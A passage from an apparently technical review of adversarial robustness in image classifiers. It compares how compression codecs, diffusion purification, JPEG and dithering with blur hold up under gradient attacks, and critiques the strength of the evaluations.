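| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |

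Realism helped in every pair. A Vision Transformer, a network of a different design, showed the same pattern, with lower accuracy under attack overall.

However, most of these attacks took only ten steps. On 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues gave the attacker up to 400 steps against CRDR.

| Attack steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
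| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The realistic version lost nearly half of its apparent robustness but remained more robust than the less realistic one. Of the images that each version classified correctly without an attack, the high-realism version still classified about 31 per cent correctly under attack and the low-realism version 17 per cent, so the gap does not come only from a difference in ordinary accuracy. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 0.3 per cent under the same 400-step attack.

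Even 19.2 per cent may be too high. At 16/255, attacks using gradients through an imitation of CRDR lowered accuracy more than attacks using gradients through CRDR itself, which suggests that the codec still hides some useful gradients. Räber and colleagues note that running CRDR several times adds to this masking. They argue that realism does not make it worse, since the network's error varies about as irregularly around an attacked image at both realism settings. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the settings, but this doesn't show that either accuracy is close to what it would be under the strongest possible attack.

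The number of attack steps also affects comparisons with other defences. In a ten-step test, CRDR's accuracy was 35.9 per cent, compared with 33.2 and 28.0 per cent for two networks trained on attacked images. The 400-step result would put CRDR below both, unless those networks also lose a lot of accuracy as the attack gets longer.

These experiments give little support to the concentration argument. The versions that generated finer detail did better than those that produced smoother, low-realism images. If simpler outputs were the source of robustness, the reverse should have happened. Räber and colleagues propose that realistic output helps because it resembles the images the classifier learned from, and because the invented detail obscures the perturbation.

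But the classifier had never trained on decoded images, which puts smooth ones at a disadvantage. CRDR's low-realism setting lowered accuracy to 46 per cent even without an attack. A network retrained on those images might lose much less accuracy, with or without an attack. The experiment shows which codec works best in front of an existing network, but not which would allow the most robust network after retraining.

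### Diffusion models and contraction

A diffusion model can also simplify an image, in a process called purification. It adds random noise and then removes noise in many small steps, pulling the image towards what the model has learned photographs look like. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification does not restore attacked images to their originals. On CIFAR-10, purification with a standard diffusion model increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked images and their originals from about 1.1 to 3.6. It also made the images less similar to the originals by a measure designed to reflect human perception.

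They attribute the robustness of these systems to two other effects, randomness and contraction.

#### Randomness

Purification uses fresh random noise every time, so the attacker has to find a perturbation without knowing what the noise will be. Liu and Wei measured how much this uncertainty contributes to robustness by fixing the noise in advance and giving it to the attacker.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | No attack | Attack with unknown noise | Attack averaged over noise draws | Attack with known noise |
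|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67–69% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The standard way to attack a defence that uses random noise is to average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Liu and Wei point out that the resulting perturbation is designed against an average system, while the defence uses a single draw. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between this perturbation and the one for the actual draw was only 0.17.

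An attacker in practice would not know the noise, so the random system would do better than 23.7 per cent. That figure measures how well the system performs when the noise is not secret. The 59.3 per cent depends on how good the averaged attack is. Liu and Wei's geometric model predicts that a perturbation closer to the best direction would lower it, but they did not find an attack on the random system with a correlation between 0.2 and 1.

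Earlier estimates of robustness also fell when the evaluations improved. Liu and Wei report that the original test of diffusion purification gave 70.6 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Two later evaluations with better gradients gave 46 to 47 per cent, and another that controlled the randomness gave 16.8 per cent.

The computation needed to attack a diffusion defence can also protect it for a while. Räber and colleagues attacked a weaker version of one, with nine diffusion steps, on 64 ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255. Average accuracy, adjusted for ordinary errors, fell to about 20 per cent, but the attack took two days on two powerful processors.

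#### Contraction

Purification with fixed noise is a deterministic map from images to images, and it keeps part of its robustness. Liu and Wei explain the remaining robustness by how much the map shrinks the neighbourhood of an image.

1. Purify a clean image with fixed noise. The result serves as a reference point.
2. Add a small random change to the clean image and purify it with the same noise. The distance from the reference point, divided by the size of the change, is the compression rate. A rate of 0.2 means that the map shrinks the change to a fifth of its size.
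3. Measure how far the classifier's nearest mistake lies from the reference point.
4. If an attack of size ε reaches the classifier at about 0.2ε, it fails whenever that mistake is further away than 0.2ε. The share of images for which this holds is the predicted accuracy under attack.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this calculation came close to the measured accuracy for three ways of running the diffusion model. The table also shows that robustness depends strongly on small differences in the rate.

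| Version | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added, then removed with randomness | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Noise removed without adding any first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise removed without randomness | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Using more diffusion steps strengthened the contraction. For the version in the first row, 10 steps gave a rate of 0.552 and 0.1 per cent accuracy under attack, while 150 steps gave 0.201 and 35.3 per cent. But with enough steps, purification moves images so far that the classifier makes more ordinary mistakes.

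Contraction resembles concentration in that both involve volume, but the reduction in volume does not predict robustness. If purification shrank distances in all 3,072 directions around a CIFAR-10 image to 0.231 of their original length, the volume of a small neighbourhood would fall by a factor of about 10¹⁹⁵⁵. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 reduces the volume far more, yet still lets a smooth perturbation through at nearly full strength.

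The compression rate alone would be misleading for blur too. Blur with σ = 1 shrinks random noise to about 0.28 of its size, the same as in the last row of the table, but an adaptive attacker doesn't use random noise. For diffusion models, the rate for random changes predicted the results of real attacks to within 6 percentage points, so the attackers apparently found few directions that the map preserved and the classifier was sensitive to.

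Contraction also helps only if the map leaves the classifier's boundaries about as far from the images as before. Halving the contrast, for example, brings them closer. Liu and Wei checked this for the diffusion models and found that distances to the nearest mistake were distributed similarly around purified and clean images, as long as ordinary accuracy stayed similar.

They also explain the contraction using Gaussian data. A small step h towards more probable images multiplies a change to the image by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in the direction of the change. With h = 0.008, a change shrinks to 20 per cent of its size where the variance is 0.01, but keeps 99.2 per cent of it where the variance is 1. The step therefore shrinks changes that are rare in the data much more than common ones.

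This mechanism uses concentration that the photographs already have. A diffusion model learns the directions in which natural images hardly vary and removes variation along them. The result fits the idea that a robust classifier can exist when data are concentrated, but it does not show that simplifying the data makes such a classifier possible. Liu and Wei measured the contraction around individual images, but that contraction does not determine a class's peak density or the separation between classes.

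#### Realism or contraction?

Liu and Wei's results also conflict with a broad reading of Räber and colleagues' claim about realism, which is how closely the processed images, as a group, resemble natural ones. Räber and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose steadily as they increased a codec's realism setting. Liu and Wei compared several purification methods with different numbers of steps and found no consistent relation between realism and robustness.

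Both findings can be true, because changing a codec's realism setting also changes other things, possibly including how strongly the codec contracts the neighbourhood of an image. Measuring CRDR's compression rate at each setting would help to separate the two explanations.

### Attacking before or after compression

All the attackers above changed the image before the defence processed it. Evans and colleagues report that compression makes attacks more damaging when the attacker changes the image afterwards, for example because a website has already compressed the photograph.

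The most striking comparison from Evans and colleagues uses a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The network was 79.3 per cent accurate without an attack. A simple attack that takes one step along the gradient reduced accuracy to 23.4 per cent on the original images, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9 per cent. When they compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy fell to 8.5 per cent.

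The difference between 8.5 and 23.4 per cent seems to come mostly from different budgets. In the same paper's results at equal ℓ∞ budgets, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the differences are small.

| Budget | Attack on the original | Attack after JPEG | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 3.9 |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 |

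Some of the remaining difference may be errors the networks would make on compressed images even without an attack. Evans and colleagues report that they did no fine-tuning, so the networks had not adapted to compression. On ImageNet, strong JPEG compression without an attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1 to 66.3 per cent.

The effect was larger for networks trained on attacked images. Across six such networks on CIFAR-100, at a budget of 8/255, a repeated attack on JPEG-compressed images left accuracy 4.5 to 8.2 points lower than the same attack on the original images. Here too, the networks may have misclassified some images after compression alone.

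The recovery to 45.9 per cent comes from an oblivious attack, which ignored the compression that followed. It shows that JPEG can erase part of a perturbation. Räber and colleagues found only 5.2 per cent accuracy for JPEG under an adaptive attack, so little of this protection may survive when the attacker expects the compression. Much of the apparent effect of the order of attack and compression therefore comes from what the attacker knows.

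Evans and colleagues attribute their findings to compression shrinking the region around each image in which the classifier gives the right label. They examined a flat slice of pixel space around each of 100 correctly classified images, with one axis along the gradient and the other in a random direction. They compressed every point in the slice before classifying it. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier labeled less of the slice correctly, and the gap between its scores for the true class and the highest-scoring other class narrowed.

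This is evidence against the idea that JPEG widens the margins of an existing network. However, checking two directions cannot find the nearest mistake in a space with thousands of dimensions, and an image is also counted as having a smaller region if JPEG alone causes the network to get it wrong.

The accompanying mathematical argument does not establish that compression reduces the distance to a mistake. Let m be the score gap after compression, L_f a limit on how fast the classifier's scores change, and L_C the largest factor by which compression stretches a small change. Evans and colleagues conclude that the distance to the decision boundary is at most m/(L_f·L_C), but their proof makes this value roughly a minimum. It shows that a change of size s alters the scores by at most L_f·L_C·s, so the label cannot change until s reaches roughly m/(L_f·L_C). JPEG also rounds, so it has no finite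 L_C near a rounding threshold.

In theory, this position of the attacker is the most favourable to the concentration argument, because the impossibility theorem then depends on the density peak of the compressed images. Measured accuracy still fell slightly, so a higher density peak evidently does not widen the margins of a network trained on other images.

### Dithering followed by blur

The best recent results for a simple transformation come from dithering, an old printing technique. Floyd–Steinberg dithering goes through an image pixel by pixel, rounds each value to one of K levels and passes the rounding error on to unvisited neighbouring pixels. Suppose five pixels in a row each have the value 0.4, there are two levels, 0 and 1, and each pixel passes its whole error to the next. The row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which still averages 0.4. Plain rounding would turn every pixel into 0.

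In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) placed this step in front of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and left the network unchanged. They tested a standard gradient attack and a stronger one, SIA, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. SIA resizes, rotates and otherwise alters copies of the image during its search, so that the perturbation survives many kinds of processing. Neither attack accounts for the defence, but an "informed" version of SIA also rounds the image during the search. The table gives classification accuracy on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs.

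| Processing | No attack | Standard attack | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| JPEG | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Rounding, 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 65.7% | – |
| Blur, σ = 3 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.3% | 84.8% | 55.4% | 45.9% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

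Dithering followed by blur lost only 2.2 points of accuracy when the attacker knew about the defence. It was also more accurate on unattacked images than a diffusion model with strong noise, which scored 80.6 per cent on those images and 79.4 per cent under SIA.

There are good reasons to doubt that 77.3 per cent is close to the worst case. The informed attack, as Belousov and colleagues describe it, accounts for the rounding but not for the blur, which is easy to model exactly. Dithering roughly preserves local averages, so a smooth perturbation should survive both the dithering and the blur. An attacker who modelled both could search for such a perturbation.

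The attack also handled the rounding poorly, because it computed gradients as if rounding left the image unchanged. In Räber and colleagues' tests, accuracy with JPEG was 18.7 per cent under an attack using this shortcut, but 5.2 per cent under one using a better approximation. With realistic CRDR, accuracy was 56.4 per cent under the shortcut and 34.5 per cent under the strongest attack.

Belousov and colleagues' results contain similar warning signs. An attacker who matched the defence by rounding to three levels half of the time left accuracy at 81.0 per cent, higher than the 79.6 per cent under the oblivious attack. Rounding to 12 levels did the most damage. When the attack rounded the image at every step, even the undefended network kept 91.6 per cent accuracy, although ordinary SIA reduced it to almost zero. Knowing the defence should not make an attacker weaker, so the search must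 have gone wrong.

With three levels, dithering and plain rounding leave the same number of possible images, 3ⁿ for n values, yet accuracy under SIA was 75.2 per cent with dithering and only 65.7 per cent with rounding. The number of possible outputs, which is one measure of simplicity, does not explain the difference. Belousov and colleagues attribute it to dithering breaking up the perturbation and spreading its effect over neighbouring pixels. That is a form of erasure, and attackers who prepare for it may be able to avoid it.

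### Networks trained on other images

Much of the accuracy loss in these experiments comes from showing a network images unlike those it was trained on. Two-level dithering lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 94.9 to 27.5 per cent without any attack, and blurring the dithered images raised it back to 89.3 per cent. Blur cannot add information about the scene, so the dithered images must already have contained information that the network could not use in that form.

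Larger networks tolerated dithering better. Belousov and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv2 on finding photographs of the same building, scored by mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct match ranks above every incorrect one. Three-level dithering lowered the smallest network's score on unaltered images from 84.5 to 77.1, but the largest network's only from 88.9 to 88.6. When attacked with SIA, the largest network still scored 88.9 with dithering alone. Adding blur reduced this to 83.2, perhaps because it removed detail that the largest network could use.

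A fair test of the concentration argument therefore requires retraining, and the evidence from retrained networks is mixed. Retraining on two-level images helped Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resist very small changes, but smoothing made digits harder to defend in Ding and colleagues' experiments. According to Belousov and colleagues, earlier work on dithering trained a small network from scratch on dithered CIFAR-10 images, but only in greyscale and with a narrow range of attacks.

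Räber and colleagues also tested realistic CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet networks available, which had been trained for robustness on ordinary rather than compressed photographs. CRDR lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 points without an attack and by 3.9 to 6.0 points under attack at a budget of 4/255. The most robust network's accuracy under attack fell from 70.7 to 66.8 per cent. Räber and colleagues suggest that the codec may discard features on which robust networks rely, or that these networks may have become too specialised in clean photographs and the kind of noise that attacks produce. Training the same networks on CRDR's output would help to distinguish between these explanations.
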